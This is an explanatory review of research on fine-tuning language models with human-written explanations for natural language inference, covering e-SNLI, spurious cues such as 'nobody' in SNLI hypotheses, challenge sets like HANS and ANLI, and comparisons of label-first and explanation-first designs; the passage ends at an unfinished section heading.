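# Training language models on human-written explanations: does it reduce reliance on spurious cues, and should the label or the explanation come first?

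## What training on explanations means, and what a spurious cue is

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers fine-tune a model for a particular task by running it on examples of the task and adjusting its numerical weights so that the answers they want become more probable. In a classification task, the answer is usually a single word, called the label. Some researchers add a sentence in which a person explains why the label is right, and train the model to write both. They do this partly so that users can see a reason next to each answer. They also hope that a model trained on explanations will rely less on features of the input that merely happen to go along with a label.

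Most experiments on this question use natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the first is true, so is the second), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The task suits the question because it has a very large training set with human explanations, the flaws in that set are well documented, and other researchers have built test sets around those flaws.

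### One sentence pair, three targets

*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest account of the training. The model receives an input text and a target text, both split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the target, it assigns a probability to the correct next token, given the input and the target tokens before it, and training raises that probability. The label is a word the model has to write, trained the same way as the rest of the target. At test time there is no target, and the model writes one token at a time, conditioning each on the input and the tokens it has already written.

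A pair reproduced by Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of explanation datasets, has the premise "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the hypothesis "A white race dog runs around his yard." The label is contradiction. The human explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. A trainer can turn this into three different targets for the same input:

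| Kind of training | Target text |
|---|---|
| Label-only training | contradiction |
| Predict-then-explain | contradiction. explanation: A race track is not usually in someone's yard. |
| Explain-then-predict | explanation: A race track is not usually in someone's yard. label: contradiction |

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) introduced the names for the two orders in *e-SNLI*. They had crowd workers explain the labels of an existing dataset and called their models PredictAndExplain and ExplainThenPredict. Later authors have not kept to this usage. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, list "explain-then-predict" as another name for the kind of model they study, although their own models write the label first. It is therefore safer to check whether the label or the explanation comes first in the target than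 to rely on the name.

The explanation in the table is free text, meaning the annotator could use any words. A highlight consists of words from the input that someone has marked as evidence. For the race dog, an annotator might mark "track" and "yard". Those are the right words, but they are connected by the fact that people do not keep race tracks in their yards. Neither sentence states that fact, so an annotator cannot highlight it. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue for this reason that highlights are necessarily inadequate for NLI and that the task needs free text.

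### Cues in the SNLI dataset

*e-SNLI* adds explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The premises are mostly photo captions, which about 2,500 crowd workers read without seeing the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the example from the instructions, the original caption describes two dogs running through a field, and the new ones say that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch.

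The labelling worked well. Four more workers judged each of 56,941 pairs, and in 98% of them at least three of the five people agreed on a label. The problem was how people write sentences when they have to produce many of them quickly. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each as a bag of words and word pairs. Without the premises, the classifier had no way to do the task, but it still chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a second large dataset covering several genres of writing, the same classifier reached about 53%.

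To find out which words gave the label away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The value is zero if the word appears equally often under every label and grows as the word becomes more concentrated under one label. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" ranked near the top for contradiction. Negating the caption is an easy way to write something false, and sleeping rules out nearly any activity a photo might show. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. "Outdoors" and "animal" signal entailment, and both appear in the example the workers saw.

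The pattern can be very strong. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training data, all of them in contradictions. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions. Ross and colleagues found 3,496 features of SNLI inputs with a statistically significant correlation with some label, though most of these probably matter little, because even a slight correlation is significant with half a million training pairs. Language models, like crowd workers, produce such patterns when they write hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on only the hypotheses and labels in SNLI scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI itself.

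A spurious cue is a feature of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the label right. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, define this causally, calling a feature spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. The line can be hard to draw. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping." All five annotators called it a contradiction, and "sleeping" is part of the reason. But it would be an error to answer "contradiction" because of that word alone, since the same hypothesis is entailed if the premise describes a man asleep on a bench. The artifacts skew the dataset as a whole but, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, do not make any single example wrong.

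A model also may not use a cue that is present in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested directly whether models use suspected cues. They had a language model rewrite inputs to remove a suspected cue while preserving the meaning relation, then measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label dropped. They confirmed 9 of 10 candidate cues in MNLI for BERT, a widely used model from 2018, and 6 for the related model RoBERTa. The contradiction cues that affected BERT had no such effect on RoBERTa.

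### Why an ordinary test set hides the problem

Researchers normally hold back part of a dataset for testing. The same workers wrote the held-back pairs under the same instructions, so "nobody" signals contradiction there too, and using the cue raises a model's test score. Gururangan and colleagues showed this by splitting the SNLI test set into an Easy part, containing the pairs their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a Hard part, containing the rest. The best of three strong models of the time scored 86.5% on the whole test set, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. Cues may not explain the whole gap, since pairs with unusual wording may be harder for other reasons. The Hard part also still contains cues, because removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

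Training can also leave a model's reliance on a spurious cue uncorrected. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines pairs in the MNLI training set in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of these pairs and something else in 261. A model that always answers "entailment" for such pairs is right about 89% of the time, so the training objective does little to push it toward a better rule.

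### Three test sets on which cues fail

McCoy and colleagues built HANS around this word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. A typical item has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor." Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail it. They generated 30,000 pairs from templates, each labeled entailment or non-entailment. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the other half. Four models trained on MNLI scored almost perfectly on the half where the shortcut works, but mostly below 10% on the half where it fails, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every item wrong in which the subject and object were swapped. HANS results need to be read separately for the two halves, because a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, the same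 as guessing.

Kaushik and colleagues instead had crowd workers edit SNLI pairs, producing what later papers call counterfactually augmented data (CAD). Workers changed one of the two sentences in a pair as little as possible so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", a worker changed "elderly woman" in the premise to "elderly person", which changed the correct label from entailment to neutral. BERT, fine-tuned on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on original test pairs and 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise. A network given only the hypotheses fell from 69.0% to 15.4%, far below chance, because the edits changed the correct label but left the hypothesis and its cues intact.

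The other half of CAD, in which people edited the hypotheses, is a weaker test. BERT scored 74.3% on it, but the hypothesis-only network still scored 53.2%, compared with 34.6% for always giving the most common label. People who edit a hypothesis evidently fall back on some of the same habits as people who write one from scratch, so a model could score well on CAD as a whole while still using cues.

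*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset built by having workers try to fool a model. Each worker saw a short passage and a label, and wrote hypotheses for that label until the model answered wrongly or they ran out of tries. Other people then checked that the label was right. There were three rounds, each against a stronger model or group of models, with test sets of 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items. In one item, the passage defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons, and the hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model answered entailment. The correct label is contradiction, though one of the three people who checked it chose neutral.

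ANLI does not target a known cue. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on it, which is reassuring, but a model can also fail because the passage is long or the item needs some outside fact. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that none of the six pre-trained models they tested, including one with 405 billion parameters (adjustable weights), exceeded 70% on ANLI's third round. A gain on ANLI is evidence of a better NLI model, but it shows much less than a gain on HANS would about which shortcut, if any, the model has stopped using.

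### Why explanations might help, and why they might not

People who explain a label mention the features that make it right, so a model that learns to write such explanations should come to give those features more weight. For example, an explanation of the race dog's label has to mention the track, which is in the premise but not the hypothesis. If the model uses the same internal representation of the pair to choose its label, the label should also depend more on those features. Ross and colleagues ask whether human explanations can lead models to "rely on human-aligned reasoning" in this way.

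The argument has a weakness even before it is tested, because explanations often contain the cue. Someone explaining the uniform example would probably write that a man cannot inspect a uniform while sleeping, which gives the model more practice at associating "sleeping" with "contradiction". The explanation adds the link between "sleeping" and the premise, and the argument depends on the model learning that link.

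The counter-hypothesis is that a model can learn to write good explanations and still use the cue to choose its label. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a large model might learn to label and to explain equally well without relying on shared information in its weights. Narang and colleagues warn that a model trained with their method "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". The training does not prevent this. In predict-then-explain, the model writes the label after seeing only the input, so the label part of the objective is the same as in label-only training, and a cue that reduces error in label-only training also reduces it here.

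Much depends on whether the same weights produce the label and the explanation. In a single model they do, so every adjustment that improves the explanations also changes the network that picks the label. In a two-model pipeline, one network writes an explanation and a second, trained separately, uses it to pick the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues' pipeline has twice as many weights as their single model (440 million against 220 million). Its second network receives only the explanation, not the premise or the hypothesis, so a cue can affect the label only through the explanation. This may still happen, because the first network has to choose a label implicitly before it can write an explanation supporting it, and it may use the cue to choose.

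The order matters because an explanation written after the label can influence the label only through training, by changing the model's weights. An explanation written before the label can also influence it at test time, because the model conditions on the explanation when choosing the label.

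## The e-SNLI corpus and its first models, 2018

Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write the explanations in e-SNLI. They showed each worker a premise, a hypothesis and the SNLI label, and asked why the label was right. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) criticises this practice for ignoring how people differ over labels. A worker who would have chosen another label still had to argue for the official one. This was probably not rare, since Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that their own accuracy on SNLI was about 70%.

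Workers first highlighted the words that mattered for the label and then wrote a sentence using them. They had to highlight at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction, and at least one in the premise for an entailment. For neutral pairs they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, because they tended to look for details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, rather than details of the hypothesis that were missing from the premise. The web page rejected explanations that had fewer than three words, copied the premise or hypothesis, used less than half of the highlighted words, or contained only highlighted words.

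For an entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise. For the other two labels, one good reason was enough. The instructions asked for sentences that make sense on their own. "Anyone can knit, not just women" was preferable to a remark that nothing shows the people to be women, which means little to someone who has not read the pair. The paper gives one example for each label (the neutral premise is shortened here):

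| Label | Premise | Hypothesis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck. | A man is touching a truck. | Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it. |
| Neutral | A child laughs in a swing while a woman stands behind her. | A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing. | Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother. |
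| Contradiction | An adult dressed in black holds a stick. | An adult is walking away, empty-handed. | Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed. |

The neutral explanation names the two words, "mother" and "daughter", that the premise does not support. The label by itself carries no such information.

Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three. A single explanation is a small sample, because people who agree on a label often have different reasons for it. *LiTEx* (2025), which sorts part of e-SNLI by type of reasoning, points out that people may even highlight the same words for different reasons.

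### How good the explanations are

Some workers saved effort by pasting both sentences into a stock phrase, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers listed these templates (56, by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count). A program flagged every explanation fewer than ten character edits away from a template, and workers rewrote the flagged explanations, which were 11% of the total. The filter caught stock phrases containing a whole premise or hypothesis but missed the same phrases filled with a few well-chosen words, and this gap later affected the models.

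The researchers then graded 1,000 random explanations themselves, giving partial credit for those with only some of the necessary reasons. The overall error rate was 9.62%, with 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailments. Entailments were harder partly because explanations had to give every reason, while workers had an incentive to keep their answers short. Many entailed hypotheses are also little more than a shortened premise, which leaves almost nothing to explain.

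An outside audit of the entailment explanations was less favourable. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, translated each premise, explanation and hypothesis into logic and checked whether the first two entail the third. They judged 37.25% of the arguments invalid. Nearly half of those only lacked a premise any reader would supply, so this standard is much stricter than that of Camburu and colleagues. The sample was also small, and its size is unclear. The paper gives it as 100 explanations, but the reported percentages are all multiples of 1/51. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, automated a similar check with GPT-4 and a theorem prover. The prover verified 36% of the e-SNLI explanations at first and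 84% after GPT-4 revised them, though low starting rates in this study often reflect errors in the translation into logic.

Another 31.37% of the explanations in the audit were valid but redundant, which is more worrying for training because a model that learns to write them learns to copy. For a premise about four people bandaging a head wound and the hypothesis "People are bandaging an injured head", the explanation is "People are bandaging an injured head wound." By contrast, the explanation for why a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument, "A violin is an instrument", at least states a fact that is in neither sentence.

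The corpus may also reflect the habits of relatively few writers. The 2018 paper reports an average of 860 explanations per worker, which cannot be right, since the total would then exceed five million. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020), a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, gives the average as 86, with a standard deviation of 403. With a spread that wide, a small group must have written a large share of the corpus.

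### Labels and explanations from the hypothesis alone

Before training a full model, Camburu and colleagues tested whether the cues that predict SNLI labels are also enough to write explanations. They trained one network to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone, and another, with the same kind of encoder, to choose the label from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 labels right, while the explanation network scored 6.83 correct explanations, counting partial credit. They concluded that relying on spurious correlations is about ten times harder when producing correct explanations than when producing correct labels.

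The tenfold gap overstates the difference, because these networks found it hard to write a correct explanation even with the premise. Their first full model, described below, got 80 of the same 100 labels right and explained 34.68% of those 80 correctly, or about 28. Adding the premise raised the label score from 66 to 80 and the explanation score from about 7 to about 28. The premise is still far more important for explaining than for labelling, as expected, since most explanations have to mention something in it.

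The thesis presents the result as evidence that models which generate correct explanations are more reliable than models which only predict correct labels. That claim goes further than the experiment supports. A model can rarely produce a correct explanation from a cue in the hypothesis alone, so a correct explanation is good evidence that the model used the premise somewhere, but not that it used the premise to choose the label. If the hypothesis has a man sleeping, for instance, a model could choose "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", then copy a verb from the premise and write that nobody can do both at once. Camburu and colleagues did not test for this, which would require training a model on explanations and evaluating it on pairs where the cue points to the wrong label.

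### The model that predicts first

PredictAndExplain extends InferSent, an existing NLI network. InferSent encodes each sentence with an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, and turns premise and hypothesis into two lists of 4,096 numbers, u and v. It combines them into one set of features,

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v],

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. A small classifier reads f and picks one of the three labels. Camburu and colleagues added a decoder, a second LSTM that reads f and writes the explanation word by word. The decoder receives the label as its first word: the correct label during training, and the classifier's own choice at test time.

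The label and the explanation thus come from different parts of the network. They share only the encoder, so any effect of the explanations on the label has to come through it. Training minimises

L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation.

The first term is the negative log-probability of the correct label, and the second is that of the human explanation. The weight α compensates for the large difference in size between them, which arises because L_explanation sums the losses on all the words. The trained model's perplexity on test explanations was 10.58, so its average uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to a choice among 10.58 equally likely words. This is a loss of about 2.4 per word, or 28 for a twelve-word explanation, whereas guessing among three labels gives a loss of only 1.1.

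The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and four decoder sizes, and kept the combination with the best label accuracy on the validation set. This combination used α = 0.6 and scored 84.37%, compared with 84.30% for InferSent without explanations. By the rough figures above, the explanation accounts for most of the total loss even at α = 0.6, so too little weight on explanations in training does not explain the lack of any real gain.

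Over five training runs, the model averaged 83.96% accuracy on the test set, and InferSent trained on labels alone averaged 84.01%. The 0.05-point difference is much smaller than the standard deviations, which were 0.26 and 0.25 points. Camburu and colleagues present this as good news, because the user gets an explanation without losing accuracy. But training on explanations did not measurably improve the classifier on this test set, where spurious cues help.

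Even when the model predicted the right label, only 34.68% of its explanations were correct. BLEU, the usual automatic measure, did not reflect these errors. It scores a text by the word sequences it shares with reference texts, and the model's explanations scored 22.40, almost the same as the 22.51 for one human explanation compared with two others for the same pair.

### The pipeline that explains first

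ExplainThenPredict is a two-model pipeline in which the second network picks the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues built two versions of the first network. One used the plain encoder and decoder described above, and the other added attention, which lets the decoder use information from individual words of the premise and hypothesis as it generates the explanation.

| Model | Label accuracy on SNLI | Correct explanations where the label was right |
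|---|---|---|
| Label-only training | 84.01% | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, plain | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Accuracy fell by more than two points and the explanations became much better. The improvement may not be due to the order, because several other things changed with it. The first network in the pipeline was trained only on explanations, with no label loss affecting its encoder. The researchers chose its settings by how well it predicted explanations, but chose the predict-first model's settings by label accuracy. The better version of the pipeline also had attention, which the predict-first model lacked. Each figure in the last column comes from the researchers' own grading of the first 100 test pairs. With roughly 80 explanations per model, the standard error is about five points.

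One of the paper's sample pairs shows that a model can give the correct label but a false explanation. The premise has a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is "A man is eating pb and j." All three models correctly answered contradiction. One explained that a man is not a woman, and the graders accepted that. Another wrote "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously", which is false, though it has the same form as a human explanation for a contradiction.

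Camburu and colleagues argue that when the pipeline gets a label right, there is more reason to trust that it did so "for the right reasons". The second network does depend on the explanation, since that is its only input, but it is less clear which information in the explanation it uses.

### Explanations that give away the label

Given the human explanations of the test pairs, but not the premises or hypotheses, the second network predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. The authors used this figure to justify splitting the task in two, but noted that an explanation may not always determine the label. For example, "A woman is a person" can explain both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

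In e-SNLI, such ambiguity is rare, and the wording of an explanation often reveals the label. Without being told to, workers tended to write "just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, "X implies Y" for entailments and "one cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) listed 28 such templates in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. When they ran the attention version of the pipeline on the SNLI test set, only 2.6% of the pairs produced an explanation that neither matched a template nor contained a negation they could remove.

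Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that this defeats much of the purpose of explaining first. The first network still has to work out the label, because writing "just because" in effect chooses neutral, and the second network only has to recognise the phrase. Consistent with this, the second network is right 96.83% of the time on human explanations, so most of the drop to about 82% must come from the first network's explanations.

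Kumar and Talukdar also tested how much a classifier relies on form. Their system writes three explanations for each pair, one arguing for each label, and a classifier then reads the pair together with the explanations. They replaced each explanation with a random one that argued for the same label but belonged to another pair. If the classifier had been using the content, its accuracy should have collapsed. Instead it fell from 91.6% to 88.1% in one version and by even less in another. They then trained the classifier on extra examples that taught it to score such mismatched explanations below the right ones. After that, the same replacement brought accuracy down from 91.3% to 35.3%, about the level of guessing. A classifier can evidently learn to read the content, but ordinary training on e-SNLI does not make it do so. (This classifier also saw the premise and hypothesis, so it could ignore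 the content of an explanation more easily than the second network of the 2018 pipeline.)

Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI give away the label. That does not necessarily make them bad explanations, since, as the researchers point out, an argument for a conclusion will usually reveal the conclusion. They are concerned about what a model learns from such explanations. When they had crowd workers rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the label. They suggest that models may learn this feature "at the expense of other information", which would help explain why training on explanations improves accuracy so little. None of the four kinds of model they trained on a tenth of SNLI differed significantly in accuracy from label-only training.

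The templates also weaken the training signal in predict-then-explain. The decoder already has the label, so it can predict "just because" and "doesn't mean" from the label alone. It needs the two sentences only to predict the words that fill the gaps. In explain-then-predict, the second network receives the stock phrases as input and can use them as a cue to the label, like "nobody" in an SNLI hypothesis.

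### Other tasks and other datasets

The 2018 paper contains one positive result, on transfer to other tasks. Camburu and colleagues froze the encoder from the predict-first model and used its sentence representations for ten other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. It did significantly better than the encoder from label-only training on four tasks and significantly worse on one. As a control, they trained a third model to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of writing an explanation. Its encoder was significantly worse on six tasks and better on two, so training a model to write just any extra text does not produce the benefit. But the gains were small, such as a rise from 88.46% to 88.78% on a test of opinion polarity. With about a dozen comparisons at the 5% level, one or two of the significant differences could also be due to chance.

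The researchers also tested the models, without further training, on NLI data from other sources:

| Training on SNLI | SICK-E | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only training | 53.27% (1.65) | 57.00% (0.41) |
| Predict-then-explain | 53.54% (1.43) | 57.16% (0.51) |
| Control: reproduce the sentences | 52.90% (1.77) | 55.38% (0.90) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations over five runs, and the gains from explanations are much smaller than these. The paper calls the improvements very small, and Camburu writes in the thesis that they do not allow a conclusion about whether explanations help on out-of-domain data. Neither dataset targets a known spurious cue, so even a clear gain would not have shown which cues, if any, the model had stopped relying on.

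When the model chose the right label, 30.64% of its explanations were correct on SICK-E, whose sentences resemble those in SNLI, but only 1.92% were correct on MultiNLI. Most of the MultiNLI explanations were nonsense or off topic. The model still chose labels on MultiNLI as accurately as InferSent did, so it did not need the ability to explain the labels in order to choose them.

Requiring the label to pass through an explanation did not help on MultiNLI either. Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt the attention pipeline with much stronger pre-trained networks, using GPT-2 to write the explanations and RoBERTa to predict the label from them. The rebuilt pipeline reached 86.22% on SNLI and 56.11% on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa reading the premise and hypothesis directly scored 91.49% and 79.29%. The pipeline was therefore about 5 points worse on familiar data and 23 points worse on unfamiliar data. If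 the explanations were steering it away from the peculiarities of SNLI, one would expect the gap to be smaller on unfamiliar data.

### Contradictory explanations from one model

In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues asked whether a model can give explanations that contradict each other. They used the attention version of the pipeline, which had the best explanations of the 2018 models. Finding contradictions by hand would have been slow, so they automated the search:

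1. Take an explanation the model has written for a test pair, and produce statements that conflict with it, by deleting a "not" or by moving the content into another label's template. "Dog is a type of animal" becomes "not every dog is animal", for example.
2. Give each conflicting statement, along with the original premise, to a second network trained to work backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis.
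3. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation is, word for word, one of the conflicting statements.

The search used the 9,824 pairs in the SNLI test set and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82, which suggests that about 443 of the 540 are genuine, a success rate of 4.51% across the test set. The true number is probably higher, since the search counted only exact matches.

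One premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and generated "Snowboarding is not done outside." For another premise, it generated one explanation that a man is not necessarily a prisoner and another that a man is a prisoner.

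Contradictions like these seem uncommon in ordinary use. The researchers found none when they read the model's explanations for the first 50 test pairs, for 20 pairs involving the word "woman" and for all 16 involving "snowboarding". The model also handled some deliberately tricky pairs well. It wrote "Not all birds are a swan" when the premise mentioned a bird and the hypothesis a swan, and "A swan is a bird" when the words were swapped.

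According to the paper, a contradiction means that either at least one of the explanations misdescribes how the model reached its answer, or the model went wrong in reaching at least one of the answers. The contradiction alone does not show which. Both possibilities cast doubt on the idea that explanations teach a model the facts behind the labels. This network had trained on more than half a million human explanations, yet a small change to the hypothesis led it to generate an explanation denying that people snowboard outdoors.

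## Predict first or explain first: the 2021 comparison

The 2018 pipeline was about two points less accurate when it explained first, but too much else changed along with the order to identify the cause. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, made a more even comparison by using the same pre-trained network and training settings for every design and varying the number of human explanations available. They concluded that predicting first is better, which is reasonable advice when explanations are scarce. But their result has little bearing on whether explanations reduce reliance on spurious cues, because in the design they favored, the explanations don't influence the label.

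The comparison used T5-Base, which has 220 million weights. T5 treats every task as text in and text out, so it can learn to write a label, an explanation or both. Narang and colleagues had already used T5 to build WT5, the model behind the label-first format described earlier. In that format, the word "explain" before the input prompts the model to give a reason after the label. WT5-Base scored 90.9% on e-SNLI, and a version with 11 billion weights scored 92.3%, against a previous best of 91.6%. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) describes 402 T5 models fine-tuned with the same format.

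### Two ways to split one probability

Call the input x, the label y and the explanation e. A model that produces both assigns a probability to the pair, and the rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

Explain, then predict: p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Predict, then explain: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

An explain-first model generates an explanation from the input alone, with probability p(e | x), and then predicts the label from the input and the explanation, with probability p(y | x, e). A label-first model predicts the label from the input alone, with probability p(y | x), which is what label-only training fits, and then generates an explanation from the input and the label, with probability p(e | x, y). In the paper's example, the premise has a land rover being driven across a river and the hypothesis has a vehicle crossing a river. An explain-first model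 generates "A land rover is a vehicle" and then uses that sentence to predict "entailment", while a label-first model predicts "entailment" and then generates the sentence to go with it.

Both products equal the same number, so the algebra favours neither order. The difference appears at test time. A label-first model simply picks the label with the highest p(y | x). To get that quantity from an explain-first model, one would have to sum over every possible explanation:

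p(y | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

This is impractical, so the model writes a single explanation and picks the most probable label given that explanation. If the explanation supports the wrong label, there are no others to outweigh it.

Jang and Lukasiewicz point to another problem, exposure bias. The term comes from text generation, where a model trains on correct preceding words but at test time continues from words it generated itself. Similarly, the predictor in an explain-first pipeline trains on human explanations but receives generated ones at test time. The human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal the correct label, so the predictor learns to rely on them. It then relies on the generated ones too, although they are wrong more often.

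Label-first designs have a milder form of the same mismatch, since the explainer trains on correct labels but receives predicted ones at test time. This can make the explanation worse, but it doesn't affect the label, which the model has already chosen.

The remedy is to train the explainer first, have it generate an explanation for every training pair, and train the predictor on those explanations. The predictor then trains on the kind of text it will get at test time, and it can also learn from pairs that no human has explained. The drawback is that this takes longer. Jang and Lukasiewicz needed more than four hours to generate explanations for the e-SNLI training set.

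### The e-SNLI results

Jang and Lukasiewicz ran each design with 10%, 30% and 100% of the human explanations. The table shows accuracy on the e-SNLI test set, averaged over three training runs, with the paper's name for each design in brackets.

| Design | 10% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network writes the label, then the explanation ("joint") | 87.65 | 89.14 | 90.91 |
| Explainer feeds a separate predictor, trained on human explanations ("explain-then-predict") | 83.87 | 87.12 | 89.22 |
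| The same, with the predictor trained on generated explanations | 90.16 | 90.21 | 90.34 |
| Predictor feeds a separate explainer ("predict-then-explain") | 90.81 | 90.81 | 90.81 |

The paper does not report how much the three runs varied. With 9,824 test pairs, sampling error alone is about 0.3 points per score, so the gap between 90.91 and 90.81 is too small to show a real difference.

The 100% column gives the cleanest estimate of exposure bias, because the two explain-first designs there differ only in whether the predictor trained on human-written or generated explanations. Switching to generated explanations raises accuracy by 1.1 points. At 10%, the same switch raises accuracy by 6.3 points, but it also gives the predictor ten times as many labelled pairs, so the gain combines both effects.

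The explain-first predictor, unlike the one in the 2018 pipeline, receives the premise and hypothesis as well as the explanation. It therefore has more input than the label-first predictor, but still scores 1.6 points lower when trained on human explanations. It seems to rely on the explanation and make little use of the premise and hypothesis. Consistent with this, Wiegreffe and colleagues' T5-Base pipeline, whose predictor receives only the explanation, scored 89.11%, so adding the premise and hypothesis made almost no difference.

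The comparison does not include a single network that writes the explanation before the label. In the table, the effect of order is therefore mixed with the effect of splitting the work between two networks, except where both designs use two. In that case, once the exposure bias is reduced, the label-first advantage at 100% is only about half a point.

### Why one design scores 90.81 every time

In the design Jang and Lukasiewicz call predict-then-explain, the predictor is a separate T5 network trained on all the labels. It never receives an explanation, in training or at test time. The bottom row of the table is therefore equivalent to label-only training, and its accuracy cannot change when fewer explanations are used, because that affects only the explainer.

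To see what this means for spurious cues, write θ for the predictor's weights and φ for the explainer's. Training maximises

log p_θ(y | x) + log p_φ(e | x, y).

The second term does not contain θ, so training on explanations cannot change the predictor's weights. If label-only training teaches a network to associate "nobody" with contradiction, this predictor learns that cue to the same degree. In a single model, both terms depend on the same weights. Among designs that give the label first, only those with shared weights make it possible for explanations to weaken the cue, though training on them may still leave it in place.

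This distinction is easy to miss because people use one name for both. In their review of earlier work, Jang and Lukasiewicz say a predict-then-explain model can be trained either by minimising both losses together, as in the 2018 model with its shared encoder, or by training a separate predictor and explainer. They class WT5 as "jointly predict-and-explain", although it also writes the label first. A reader who learns that "predict-then-explain" keeps its accuracy with few explanations could easily misapply the finding to WT5, or wrongly conclude that explanations had made the predictor more robust.

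The paper's sample outputs show how independent the two networks are. For a premise about a bird flapping its wings on the water and the hypothesis "The duck is swimming in the lake", the predictor wrongly chose contradiction. Given that label, the explainer wrote "A bird is not a duck." Given the correct label, neutral, it wrote that not all birds are ducks and that flapping wings does not imply swimming. Jang and Lukasiewicz count this independence as an advantage, since a user can request an explanation supporting each label and compare them. But the explainer would write the same explanation for a given label however that label was chosen, so the explanation carries no information about why the predictor chose it.

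The bottom row, label-only training, is most useful as a baseline for the single model, which scored 0.10 points higher with all the explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues made the same comparison with the same network and found that the single model scored 0.14 points lower (90.81% against 90.95%). So explanations made no visible difference on the ordinary test set, as in 2018.

### How many explanations each design needs

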